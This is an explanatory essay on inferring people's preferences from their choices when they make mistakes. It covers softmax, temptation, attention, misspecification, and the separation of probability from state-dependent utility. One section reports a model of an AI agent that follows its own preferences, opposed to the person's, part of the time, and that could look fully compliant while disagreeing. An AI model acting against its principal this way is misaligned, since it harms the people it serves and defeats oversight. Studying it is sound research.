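Behaviour alone is compatible with any preferences, so an analyst who allows for mistakes has to assume something about what those mistakes are like. Economists and computer scientists have tried many such assumptions. Some describe the errors in detail, and others only specify which choices to trust.

### Random slips

The most common assumption is that people slip at random, and that they make costly slips less often than cheap ones. The softmax rule turns this into a formula. When someone chooses from several options, the probability that they choose a is

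P(a) = exp(αU(a)) / [exp(αU(a)) + exp(αU(b)) + …],

where U is their utility function and the sum in the brackets runs over all the options. The number α measures how reliable they are. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. If we write u(a) for exp(αU(a)), the formula becomes u(a) / [u(a) + u(b) + …], which economists call the Luce rule after the psychologist Duncan Luce.

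Suppose the commuter faces the same conditions on 100 mornings and takes the train on 80 of them. If the commuter never made mistakes, this record would make sense only if the bus and the train were equally good. Under softmax, odds of 4 to 1 mean that α × [U(train) − U(bus)] is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. The record gives only this product, not α or the utility difference separately. But if the train fare then rises by $1 and the commuter starts taking the train half the time, we can separate them. Assuming utility is proportional to money, the train was worth $1 more than the bus at the old fares, and α is about 1.39 per dollar.

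Softmax with a positive α excludes the anti-greedy commuter, who reliably picks the worst option. It also requires the analyst to assign the highest utility to whatever the person chooses most often. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An analyst using softmax could predict this person's behaviour very well and still get their values wrong. A longer record would average out random slips, but each further day of smoking makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

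Fitting softmax to choices can give the wrong preferences even when the decision maker makes no mistakes. Softmax assumes that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a well-known counterexample, a commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. A commuter who doesn't care about colour would probably still take the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. Someone who fitted softmax to these new choices would conclude that the commuter prefers the train to either bus, although the earlier choices implied that the commuter valued the train and the red bus equally.

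### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues wanted to infer both the smoker's preferences and the kind of error the smoker makes. They modelled two departures from rational choice: false beliefs, and a tendency to overvalue whatever is available immediately. They modelled this tendency with hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of an outcome d days away by 1 + d. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because $110 / 2 is $55. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because $110 / 32 is more than $100 / 31. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

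In the simulated town that Evans and colleagues used, Alice sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Her walk makes sense if she preferred the café and failed to foresee the temptation. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a branch of the same chain nearer her starting point, and if she had wanted the café all along, she would have walked past the shop. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

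A computer program tried many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and degrees of foresight, and calculated how probable each was given the walk. It found that either Alice's choices were very noisy or she had failed to foresee the temptation. If she had failed to foresee it, she must have preferred the café to the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. In another test, an agent chose doughnuts on two occasions and the café on one, after a detour like Beth's. The program calculated a 0.59 probability that the agent preferred the café. A version without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

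The researchers then asked people to interpret the same walks. When 120 participants knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had seen it favour the café before, they rated temptation as the best explanation for both Alice and Beth. Without that background, other participants more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as Alice liking the second doughnut shop better. The program's three most probable explanations matched theirs. For the agent with two doughnut visits, 54 percent of 50 participants (plus or minus 7 points) inferred a preference for the café. That is close to the program's 59 percent but also compatible with an even split.

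These experiments measured the program's accuracy only against human judgement, so they show that it shares people's assumptions about error, which may be wrong. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to this standard. The method also depends on which errors and motives the analyst includes in the model. If Beth takes a detour because she likes long walks and the model leaves out that motive, her detour will look like an effort to resist doughnuts.

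### Bets that expose a mistake

An analyst can sometimes detect a false belief by offering bets on something with known odds. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) imagine a person who has just watched a fair coin land heads six times and can now bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads wins $1 with probability 0.55, and a correct bet on tails wins $1 with probability 0.45. The person bets on tails. If p is the probability they assign to tails, their choice implies that 0.45p > 0.55(1 − p), so p must be above 0.55, although the true probability is 0.5.

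If the same person bets on heads after a run of tails, and has no favourite before seeing any flips, the pattern suggests the gambler's fallacy, the belief that the other side is "due". The analyst can now use this mistaken belief to interpret other choices. In Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), the person has seen three heads and chooses between two gambles on the next flip:

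| Gamble | If heads | If tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen | 4 apples | 4 oranges |
| Rejected | 5 oranges | 5 apples |

At the true odds, the rejected gamble gives the same chance of each fruit, and one more piece of whichever fruit the person wins. But the person thinks tails is more likely and has given up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, so they must like oranges more than apples. An analyst who assumed the person knew the true odds could not have explained the choice or learned anything from it.

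The inference from bets to beliefs assumes that a dollar is worth as much after heads as after tails. Someone could defend a bettor's rationality by saying that the bettor simply enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky", which seems fair for coins. The assumption is riskier for events that matter to people. A late bus, for example, makes money for a taxi more valuable. The method also requires that the same fallacy affect both the bets and the choices the analyst wants to interpret.

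Kőszegi and Rabin argue that the standard method also needs untestable assumptions. Someone who always shares when given the chance may enjoy sharing, or may share only to avoid guilt and be happier without the chance. Even if this person is perfectly rational, we cannot tell which is true from their choices about whether to share, because they make those choices only when sharing is possible. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people's well-being depends on what they get, not on what they could have had.

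### Trusting only consistent choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that requires no theory of error. It ranks x above y if, roughly, the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose the commuter picks the bus when booking the night before and the train when buying a ticket at the station, but never takes a taxi when either is available. The rule ranks both the bus and the train above the taxi but does not rank the bus against the train.

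The ranking cannot be circular if the person would choose something from any set of options. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x. With all three available, x would rule out y, y would rule out z, and z would rule out x, so the person would choose nothing.

How much this rule leaves unranked depends on how consistent people are. Bouacida and Martin (2019) applied two cautious approaches of this kind to standard datasets from laboratories and everyday life, and found little ambiguity for most individuals about what someone choosing on their behalf should select.

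But an unambiguous ranking can still be wrong. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion never overrules a choice, so it treats a consistent mistake as a preference. By this criterion, a daily smoker is better off with cigarettes than without them, and a patient who always picks up the wrong pills prefers those pills. An analyst can exclude choices made under a misunderstanding, but then needs a way to identify them.

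One way to identify mistakes is to let people correct their own choices. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), participants had a financial incentive to say which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that violated an axiom they had endorsed. Many revised their choices to satisfy the axiom. These revisions are better evidence of a mistake than an economist's opinion, although someone who gives in easily when questioned might also revise a choice that was right for them.

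### Options that go unnoticed

Bernheim and Rangel's rule also goes wrong if the commuter has never heard of the bus. The commuter never takes the bus when the train is running, so the rule ranks the train higher. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, asked when an analyst can be sure that a person noticed the option they turned down.

Some preferences can be recovered by assuming that people choose the best of the options they notice, and that removing an option they haven't noticed doesn't change which others they notice. Suppose a commuter can take a train, a bus or a tram, and chooses the train. One day the bus isn't running, and the commuter takes the tram instead of the train. If the commuter hadn't noticed the bus before, they would still have taken the train. So the commuter did notice the bus, and prefers the train to it.

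The same two choices don't show how the commuter ranks the train against the tram. Perhaps the commuter prefers the tram and overlooked it on the first day, or prefers the train and overlooked it on the second. Under the standard assumptions these choices would contradict each other, because the commuter picked each option when the other was available. Removing the bus doesn't change the choice of the commuter who has never heard of it, so the analyst rightly draws no conclusion.

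The assumption about removing options can easily fail. Suppose the commuter reads all of a two-line departure board but only the top line of a three-line one. With "train", "bus" and "tram" on the board, the commuter sees only the train and takes it. Without the bus, the commuter sees both the train and the tram and takes the tram, which they prefer. The analyst concludes that the commuter noticed the bus and liked it less than the train, but the commuter never saw the bus and might have liked it best.

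### Attention as a cost

Economists who study rational inattention assume that people decide how much to find out before they choose. The commuter might know today's fares but not today's delays, and checking takes effort. In a model by Matějka and McKay, the commuter optimally balances this effort against the benefit of a better choice. *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) works out what an analyst can then learn from the choices.

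The model leads to a modified softmax rule. When the options' payoffs today are v(a), v(b) and so on, the probability of choosing a is

P(a) = w(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / [w(a) exp(v(a)/λ) + w(b) exp(v(b)/λ) + …].

Here λ is the utility the commuter gives up for each unit of information, and the weight w(a) is the probability of choosing a, averaged over all the conditions the commuter thinks possible. If λ is close to zero, the commuter almost always picks what is best today. If λ is very large, the commuter learns nothing and picks whatever seems best on average.

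An analyst who assumes ordinary softmax can mistake the effect of the weights for a difference in value. Suppose the train is usually better and has a weight of 0.8. On a day when the bus and the train would be equally good, the commuter still takes the train with probability 0.8. If the analyst knew only how often the commuter chose each option on such days, they would infer that the train was better on those days too.

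Comparing different days can remove this error. Taking logarithms of the odds between the train and the bus gives

log [P(train) / P(bus)] = log [w(train) / w(bus)] + [v(train) − v(bus)] / λ.

Today's delays don't affect the weights, because the commuter doesn't know about them before deciding how much to check. If the analyst compares two days with the same fares and different delays, the weights cancel. Kristensen and Zhu show that choices among three or more options can therefore identify both the cost of information and how delays affect utility, once the analyst fixes a zero and a unit. This requires enough variation in the data and no hidden differences between the people in it. The analyst doesn't need to know what delays the commuters expect, and their expectations can be wrong.

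The effect of fares is harder to recover. Because the commuter knows the fares in advance, fares influence both today's payoffs and the weights. An analyst who knows the commuter's expectations can calculate the weights and separate the two influences, but otherwise must assume much more about how fares enter utility. If people also differ in ways the analyst can't observe, and the analyst doesn't know their expectations, Kristensen and Zhu find no general way to identify the effect of fares unless those expectations are close enough to the truth. Kristensen and Zhu assume throughout that the analyst knows which facts people have in advance and which they have to find out.

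### Where a doctor draws the line

Although uncertainty has mostly made the analyst's job harder so far, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that it can also help. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose negative test was certain to be right, so an analyst can't learn from that decision how an official weighs public health against freedom of movement. The analyst can learn more from a decision about a traveller with some symptoms and no test.

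The main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one carries a loss of c, and failing to treat someone who is carries a loss of 1 − c. (Any two losses can be rescaled to add up to 1, as long as the right decision is always better than the wrong one.) If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q) × c with treatment and q × (1 − c) without it. The doctor should treat when (1 − q) × c ≤ q × (1 − c), which simplifies to q ≥ c.

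The doctor's values therefore appear as a threshold. If the doctor treats patients whose probability of a heart attack is at least 0.1 and no others, c is 0.1, and a missed heart attack is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. To find the threshold, the analyst calculates q for each patient and looks for the value at which the decisions change.

This works only if some patients have probabilities near the threshold. To estimate c to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, it is enough to observe

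m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p measures how densely patients cluster around the threshold. If their probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. With a tenth as many patients near the threshold, the number rises to 738. If every diagnosis is certain, a doctor who always decides correctly could have any value of c, and no amount of data will help.

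Laidlaw and Russell also consider doctors who don't make the best use of the evidence. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but uses them as well as possible. If the analyst knows this, they can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two readings alone and look for the threshold in that probability. The formula for the number of decisions required is the same as before.

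If the analyst doesn't know which readings the doctor uses, they have to work that out from the same decisions. This is still possible under a further assumption, that a small change in the doctor's trade-off can't suddenly make the doctor's rule much harder to mimic with other readings. But the analyst needs more data. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many decisions when ε is small, compared with twice as many when the readings are known.

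Some assumption of this kind seems necessary. Laidlaw and Russell show that even unlimited data doesn't identify c if we assume only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as the best possible ones, without saying why they fall short. Doctors with slightly different values could all have made the same nearly optimal decisions.

Laidlaw and Russell also assume that the doctor and the analyst both know the true probabilities. Suppose a doctor with a threshold of 0.2 thinks heart attacks are twice as likely as they are. The doctor starts treating patients whose true probability is 0.1, so the analyst concludes that the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the doctor actually considers it four times as bad. The analyst could make the same mistake when checking whether doctors apply different thresholds to patients with and without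 insurance, a use Laidlaw and Russell propose for their method.

### Two utility functions in one record

Choices may sometimes reflect two sets of preferences. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, considers an AI agent that chooses for a person but may also have its own preferences. With probability α (a different α from the one in softmax), the agent follows a Luce rule based on the person's utilities, and otherwise it follows one based on its own. Suleymanov calls α the agent's compliance and the similarity between the two sets of utilities its alignment.

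If the analyst can observe both the person's choices and the agent's, the two quantities can usually be separated. In one of Suleymanov's examples there are three options, x, y and z:

| Options available | Choice | Person | AI agent | Agent's own rule (inferred) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x, y, z | x | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| x, y, z | y | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| x, y, z | z | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
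| x, y | x | 3/5 | 7/15 | 1/3 |
| x, y | y | 2/5 | 8/15 | 2/3 |

The agent chooses x and y equally often when z is available, but chooses x over y at odds of 7 to 8 when it isn't. A single Luce rule can't produce this change. To find α, the analyst works out how large a share of the person's rule to subtract from the agent's choices so that the remainder follows a Luce rule. Here the share is one half. The remainder favours y over x by 2 to 1 in both cases, and the agent's own utilities for x, y and z are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. The person's are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, so the agent has the opposite ranking.

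This calculation is impossible if the agent always chooses as the person would. It may share the person's preferences, or have quite different ones and comply perfectly. Suleymanov points out that a small drop in compliance would be harmless in the first case but could be harmful in the second.

When the analyst sees only the agent's choices, four or more options are generally enough to recover both utility functions, but not to tell which is the person's and which is the agent's. If the agent follows one function three quarters of the time and the other one quarter of the time, the choices would be the same whichever function was the person's. The analyst can still measure how much the two functions disagree. To tell which is whose, the analyst has to assume either that the agent follows the person's utilities more than half the time or that it does so less than half the time. The mathematics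 would be the same for a person who acts sometimes on considered preferences and sometimes on impulse, and the choices wouldn't show which utility function was the considered one.

The model's weak point is that it treats a departure from the Luce rule as a sign of a second set of preferences. An agent might book the train half the time and split the rest evenly between the red and blue buses because it has no preference about colour. Its choices would almost exactly fit a mixture of one utility function that strongly favours the train and another that strongly favours the buses, so the analyst would wrongly report a severe disagreement.

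### When the error model is slightly wrong

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred preferences get worse as the model departs from the truth. Other researchers had tried to make the models more accurate, either by adding details by hand or by learning the model from data. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate instead set out to find exactly which departures each of the common models can tolerate.

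Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that for a very wide class of models, arbitrarily small errors can remove any guarantee that the inferred preferences are accurate. The error might be in the record of behaviour, in the analyst's account of how actions lead to outcomes, or in the discount factor, which measures how much less people value a reward for each step of delay. An analyst with a slightly wrong model may still get good answers, but Skalse and Abate conclude that reliable inference in the real world may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee.

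A small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred value of a delayed outcome. Suppose someone is indifferent between a reward worth 1 today and an outcome a year from now. If they multiply the outcome's value by 0.99 for each day of delay, it must be worth about 39 when it arrives. If they multiply by 0.98, it must be worth about 1,600. An analyst who misjudges the daily discount factor by one percentage point would therefore misjudge how much the person values the outcome by a factor of about 41.

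## Why do choices not separate probabilities from utilities?

Suppose the chooser makes no mistakes, and an analyst knows this and has seen them choose between every pair of acts. The analyst still can't tell how likely the chooser thinks each state is, or how much an outcome is worth to them in one state compared with another. The separability assumption lets the analyst work out both, but the analyst can't tell from choices between acts whether the assumption is true.

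### Rescaling the probabilities

In Savage's formula, an outcome has the same utility in every state. If we drop this restriction, we allow state-dependent utility, which is utility for an outcome that varies with the state in which the person receives it. If u(s, x) is the utility of outcome x in state s, the subjective expected utility of an act f becomes

U(f) = p(s₁) × u(s₁, f(s₁)) + p(s₂) × u(s₂, f(s₂)) + …

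Suppose the probabilities p are all positive. Replace them with any other positive probabilities q, and multiply every utility in state s by p(s)/q(s). The term for state s is now

q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(s, f(s)) = p(s) × u(s, f(s)),

because the two q(s) cancel. No term has changed, so every act keeps its expected utility and the person makes exactly the same choices.

The commuter was indifferent between $100 if the bus is late and a 0.2 chance of $100 from a roulette wheel. If money is worth the same to them every day, their probability of a late bus is 0.2, and each bet has an expected utility of 0.2 × 100 = 20. But they would also be indifferent if their probability were only 0.1 and money were worth twice as much to them on late days and 8/9 as much on punctual ones. The bet on the bus would then have an expected utility of 0.1 × 200 = 20. The wheel pays out on late and punctual days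 alike, so its expected utility would be 0.2 × (0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 88.9), which is also 20. The analyst therefore can't tell from the commuter's indifference which account is right.

Choices reveal the products p(s) × u(s, x), though not completely. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) calls these products values, and they are enough to predict every choice between acts. The analyst can multiply all the values by the same positive number, or add a constant to all the values in one state, without changing these predictions. Adding the constant changes every act's total by the same amount.

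Utilities in different states are therefore about as hard to compare as the utilities of different people. An analyst can change the unit of utility in one state and adjust that state's probability to compensate. The analyst can also add a constant to all the utilities in one state without changing the predicted choices, so the choices don't show which state the person would rather be in, even if the analyst knows the right probabilities.

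This is compatible with Savage's proof that exactly one probability function fits a person's preferences, because Savage allowed only utility functions that give an outcome the same utility in every state. If we also allow utilities that vary by state, as Baccelli points out, any probability function fits as long as it is positive for every event on which the person cares how a bet pays. The person's choices then show only that they don't consider those events impossible.

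### An insurance policy

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the example of a man paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome, a neurological condition, who may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying a $10,000 insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. How likely does she think he is to recover?

If he recovers, the policy will have cost her $10,000. If he stays paralysed, it will have gained her $90,000, which is the payout minus the premium. Suppose her utility is proportional to money in each state, and let r be the value of an extra dollar if he recovers divided by its value if he doesn't. Because she is indifferent, the expected loss must equal the expected gain:

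P(recovery) × r × 10,000 = P(paralysis) × 90,000.

If a dollar is worth the same either way, r is 1. Recovery must then be nine times as likely as paralysis, so her probability of recovery is 0.90. But she loves her husband, and money may be worth more to her if the two of them can enjoy it together. If it is worth three times as much, recovery is only three times as likely as paralysis, and her probability is 0.75. Other values of r give other answers:

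| Value of a dollar if he recovers, compared with if he stays paralysed | Her probability that he recovers |
| --- | --- |
| One third as much | 0.96 |
| The same | 0.90 |
| 3 times as much | 0.75 |
| 9 times as much | 0.50 |
| 81 times as much | 0.10 |

The top row would make sense if she expected to need the money for nursing care.

Offering her other policies doesn't separate her probability from her utilities. Suppose the same cover costs $20,000. If r is 1 and her probability is 0.90, she compares an expected loss of 0.90 × 20,000 = 18,000 with an expected gain of 0.10 × 80,000 = 8,000. If r is 3 and her probability is 0.75, the loss is 45,000 and the gain is 20,000. The loss is 2.25 times the gain in both cases, so she turns the policy down either way. An analyst can therefore use any row of the table to predict which insurance she will buy, but can't tell from her choices whether she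 has understood her husband's prognosis.

Her decisions about insurance also don't show how much she wants him to recover. His recovery might matter more to her than any amount of money, or not at all. The policy doesn't affect his chances, so the value of his recovery adds the same amount to her expected utility whether or not she buys the policy.

### Four husbands

Tsakas adapted this example from a letter that the economist Robert Aumann sent to Savage in 1971. Jacques Drèze, who had worked on the problem since the early 1960s, published the letter in a 1987 book as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. In Aumann's version, Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and the question is whether his bets reveal how likely he thinks she is to survive.

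Baccelli considers four ways in which Mrs Smith's death might change the utility of money for her husband. In each, $x has utility x for him if she lives, and he assigns a definite probability to her death. The last column shows what an analyst using Savage's method would conclude from his bets.

| Mr Smith if she dies | Utility of $x if she dies | His probability that she dies | Conclusion from his bets |
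| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent ranking of events by likelihood |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | Her death has probability 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | Her death has probability 1/3 |

The cautious husband loses his taste for risk if his wife dies. Suppose he can bet on her death, or on her survival together with a win on a one-in-five lottery ticket. He gives the first event a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.1. For a prize of $100, the first bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the second has 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the second. For a prize of $9, the figures are 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers the first. Judging by his bets, which event is more likely depends on the size of the prize, which violates one of Savage's axioms.

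The ascetic husband will give up worldly things if his wife dies, and would then rather not win money. So he prefers a bet on something impossible, which never pays, to a bet on her death. This violates Savage's axiom of State Neutrality, because he ranks sums of money one way if she lives and the opposite way if she dies. An analyst who sees enough of either man's bets will discover that Savage's method doesn't apply to that man.

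The downhearted husband thinks his wife is as likely to live as to die. If she died, he would carry on but enjoy everything half as much. A bet that pays $1 if she lives is therefore worth 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 to him, and a bet that pays $1 if she dies is worth 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An analyst who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him in both states concludes that he thinks she is twice as likely to live as to die. His bets satisfy all of Savage's axioms. A man who thought her chance of survival was 2/3, and whose enjoyment of money didn't depend on whether she lived, would make the same bets.

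The devastated husband also satisfies all the axioms. He would give up nothing now for money he would receive only if his wife died, and a man certain of her survival would bet the same way. Confusing the two men could be dangerous. Baccelli imagines that Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and that his wife wants his expert opinion before she agrees to it. A decision theorist who relied on his bets would tell her he was certain she would live, when he thought her chances were even.

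In another of Baccelli's examples, a local expert expects a certain candidate to win an election, but thinks the win would be such a disaster that money would mean nothing to her afterwards, so she won't bet on the candidate at any odds. A foreigner who took her bets as forecasts would expect the candidate to lose.

### What the axioms leave open

Economists distinguish state-independent preferences from state-independent utility. A person has state-independent preferences if their ranking of outcomes and their attitude to risk are the same in every state. They have state-independent utility if each outcome is worth the same to them in every state. The downhearted husband has state-independent preferences but not state-independent utility. Choices can show that someone's preferences depend on the state, as the cautious and ascetic husbands' preferences do, but they can't show that someone's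 utility is state-independent.

For any two states in which something matters to the person, Savage's axioms require that u(s₁, x) = a + b × u(s₂, x) for every outcome x, where a and b are constants and b is positive. The square root of x and x are not related in this way, so the cautious husband violates the axioms. For the downhearted husband, a is 0 and b is 2 if s₁ is the state in which his wife lives. State-independent utility would require b to be 1, but the analyst can turn any other b into 1 by changing the probabilities.

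Payments the analyst doesn't know about can also make utility state-dependent. Suppose the wife in the insurance example will receive a gift from her relatives if her husband recovers. If her utility is proportional to money, the gift adds a constant to her utility in that state and doesn't affect her choices. If her utility is the square of her total wealth, as in one of Tsakas's examples, the gift changes which gambles she would accept in that state. No state-independent utility function for the sums the analyst can see then fits her choices.

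State-independent preferences guarantee that some state-independent utility function fits the choices. Saying that this function is the right one requires a further assumption. The economist Edi Karni, quoted in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019), calls this assumption a convention with no implications for choice.

Tsakas explains historically why economists so often confuse the two ideas. Early decision theorists wanted to predict choices and to give subjective probability a sound definition, and the state-independent account served both purposes. When later researchers became interested in what people actually believe, they treated its probabilities as the person's beliefs. Nearly all standard methods for eliciting beliefs with incentives still measure those probabilities.

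### Dollars and yen

Choices don't separate probabilities from utilities even when the uncertainty is about something less personal than illness or death, and a dollar seems to be worth the same whatever happens. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 2016, first published in 1990) shows why, using a coherent agent, meaning one whose choices satisfy all the usual axioms.

Suppose that tomorrow a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen. The agent is indifferent between three tickets, each of which pays $1 at a different one of these rates and nothing at the other two. An analyst who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent at every exchange rate concludes that each rate has a probability of 1/3.

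A second analyst thinks in yen. The first ticket pays ¥100 if a dollar is worth ¥100, the second pays ¥125 if a dollar is worth ¥125, and the third pays ¥150 if a dollar is worth ¥150. These are the same three tickets, so the agent is still indifferent between them. The second analyst assumes that a yen is worth the same at every rate, and that utility is proportional to the number of yen. The ticket with the largest payment must then be the least likely to pay:

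| Yen per dollar | Ticket pays | Probability if dollars have constant utility | Probability if yen have constant utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $1 or ¥100 | 0.333 | 0.405 |
| 125 | $1 or ¥125 | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| 150 | $1 or ¥150 | 0.333 | 0.270 |

You can check the last column by multiplying each probability by the number of yen. The product is about 40.5 every time, so the tickets are equally good.

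The second analyst's probabilities are an example of rescaling. This analyst values a dollar at 100, 125 or 150 units of utility, depending on the exchange rate, and the probabilities have to fall as these utilities rise. Both analysts have used the standard method correctly. If each tested the agent's preferences in their own currency, the agent would pass both tests.

We might side with the second analyst if the agent lived in Tokyo and bought only local goods whose prices in yen didn't depend on the exchange rate. The first analyst's assumption would be more plausible if the agent did all their shopping in New York. An agent who bought goods from both countries might fit neither assumption. But we can't learn these facts about the agent's life and about prices from the agent's choices between tickets.

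### Other starting points

The problem also arises under axioms weaker than Savage's. In a 1987 paper, the statistician Herman Rubin started from such axioms and found that they lead to a single weighting of outcomes in states. This weighting combines probability with utility, and the axioms provide no unique way to separate the two.

Ramsey's approach doesn't avoid the problem either. It starts by finding an event with a probability of one half to use as a measuring device. In the version some of his followers use, an event qualifies if the person is always indifferent to swapping the prizes. For example, they like "$100 if it happens and $20 if it doesn't" exactly as much as "$20 if it happens and $100 if it doesn't". But Baccelli shows that the same indifference fits a probability of 1/3 if prizes are worth twice as much when the event happens, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

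Ramsey had a stricter condition, that the person not care whether the event happens. This makes it more plausible that a prize is worth the same either way. But bets on an event can't show whether someone cares about it, for the same reason that the wife's choice of insurance can't show how much she wants her husband to recover.

Some theories that depart from expected utility are less vulnerable to rescaling. Rescaling works when each state has the same probability whichever act the person considers. Suppose instead that Mr Smith thinks the probability of success lies somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4, and judges every bet by the least favourable probability in that range. He will use 1/4 for bets that pay more if his wife lives and 3/4 for bets that pay more if she dies. To rescale his utilities, an analyst would need one pair of multipliers that worked with both probabilities. The only such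 pair is 1 and 1, which leaves the utilities unchanged.

Baccelli proves a general version of this result, assuming that utility depends on the state in the same way for every act. But the range from 1/4 to 3/4 may partly reflect how much Mr Smith dislikes uncertainty, so we can't treat it as a measure of his beliefs alone. The proof also doesn't help with people who do maximise expected utility, whom many decision theorists consider the most rational.

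### Savage's reply

Savage answered Aumann by redescribing the outcomes. On this view, Mr Smith stands to win either "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed". These are different outcomes, so they can have different utilities even if utility never depends on the state. All four husbands would then have ordinary preferences among outcomes.

This redescribes outcomes in the same way as replacing "lemonade" with "lemonade in hot weather", and it has the same problem with impossible acts. Mr Smith would have to rank an act that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" whether the operation succeeds or fails. Most of the redescribed acts are impossible in this way. With two states, only one in four puts every outcome in a state where it could occur. With three states the share is one in 27, and with ten it is one in ten billion.

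Leaving out the impossible acts brings the original problem back. The outcome "$50 and the operation has failed" can then occur only if the operation fails, and every other outcome can likewise occur in only one state. Assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state therefore restricts nothing. Any positive probabilities will fit Mr Smith's choices if the analyst adjusts the utilities to match.

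Keeping the impossible acts doesn't solve the problem either. Even if Mr Smith could rank them, the analyst would have to assume that "$50 and the operation has succeeded" is worth as much to him in a state where the operation fails as in one where it succeeds. Without that assumption, the utilities of the redescribed outcomes can be rescaled just as those of the sums of money were.

Baccelli also objects that, under this reply, no possible behaviour would count as an example of state-dependent utility, because the analyst can redescribe the outcomes whenever utility seems to depend on the state. Savage, by contrast, presented the axioms as conditions that a person's preferences might or might not satisfy. And insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health, which causes them no particular trouble because they are usually not trying to find out what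 the person believes.

Another defence of the state-independent account is that it is simpler than its rivals and predicts the same choices. Baccelli accepts this as a good reason to use it for prediction. But people usually appeal to simplicity to defend an assumption that a theory badly needs and the evidence doesn't quite support. Here the evidence fits equally well with or without the assumption of state-independence, and economists need it only to infer beliefs from bets.

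The analyst reached a probability of 0.90 for the wife in the insurance example only by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not her husband recovers. Someone might deny that there is any fact about what she believes beyond the number in the most convenient model of her choices, in which case the analyst who reports 0.90 hasn't missed anything. But if the assumption behind that number is a convention, then so is how much she values money in each state, and an analyst who set out to discover her utilities has learned less from her choices than it seemed.

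In correspondence that Tsakas quotes, Savage calls the problem "serious" but is "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Economists have since suggested several ways to obtain the missing information from other kinds of choice, but none has become standard.

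## Can richer choices separate them?

The wife's insurance decisions can't reveal how likely she thinks her husband is to recover, because she makes all of them with the same beliefs. They fit a probability of 0.75 if a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he recovers as when he doesn't, and a probability of 0.9 if it is worth the same either way.

We can tell the two accounts apart if we also see what she would do at a different probability. If his chance of recovery were 0.5, the first account implies that she would pay up to $25,000 for $100,000 of cover, because 0.5 × 3 × 25,000 = 0.5 × 75,000. The second implies that she would pay up to $50,000. Most proposed solutions involve finding choices like this, in which the probabilities change and the utilities don't. Such choices are hard to find, and it is hard to justify the claim that the utilities stay the same.

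### Imagined odds

Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind suggested in 1983 that the analyst stipulate the new probability. We could ask the wife how much she would pay for the policy if her husband's chance of recovery were 0.5. An answer of $25,000 would mean that a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. Her real insurance decision then implies that her own probability of his recovery is 0.75.

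In *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000), Karni and Philippe Mongin point out that this method depends on an arbitrarily stipulated probability, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. If we had stipulated 0.9 instead, the wife's reply might have implied that a dollar was worth only twice as much if her husband recovered. We would then have calculated her own probability as about 0.82.

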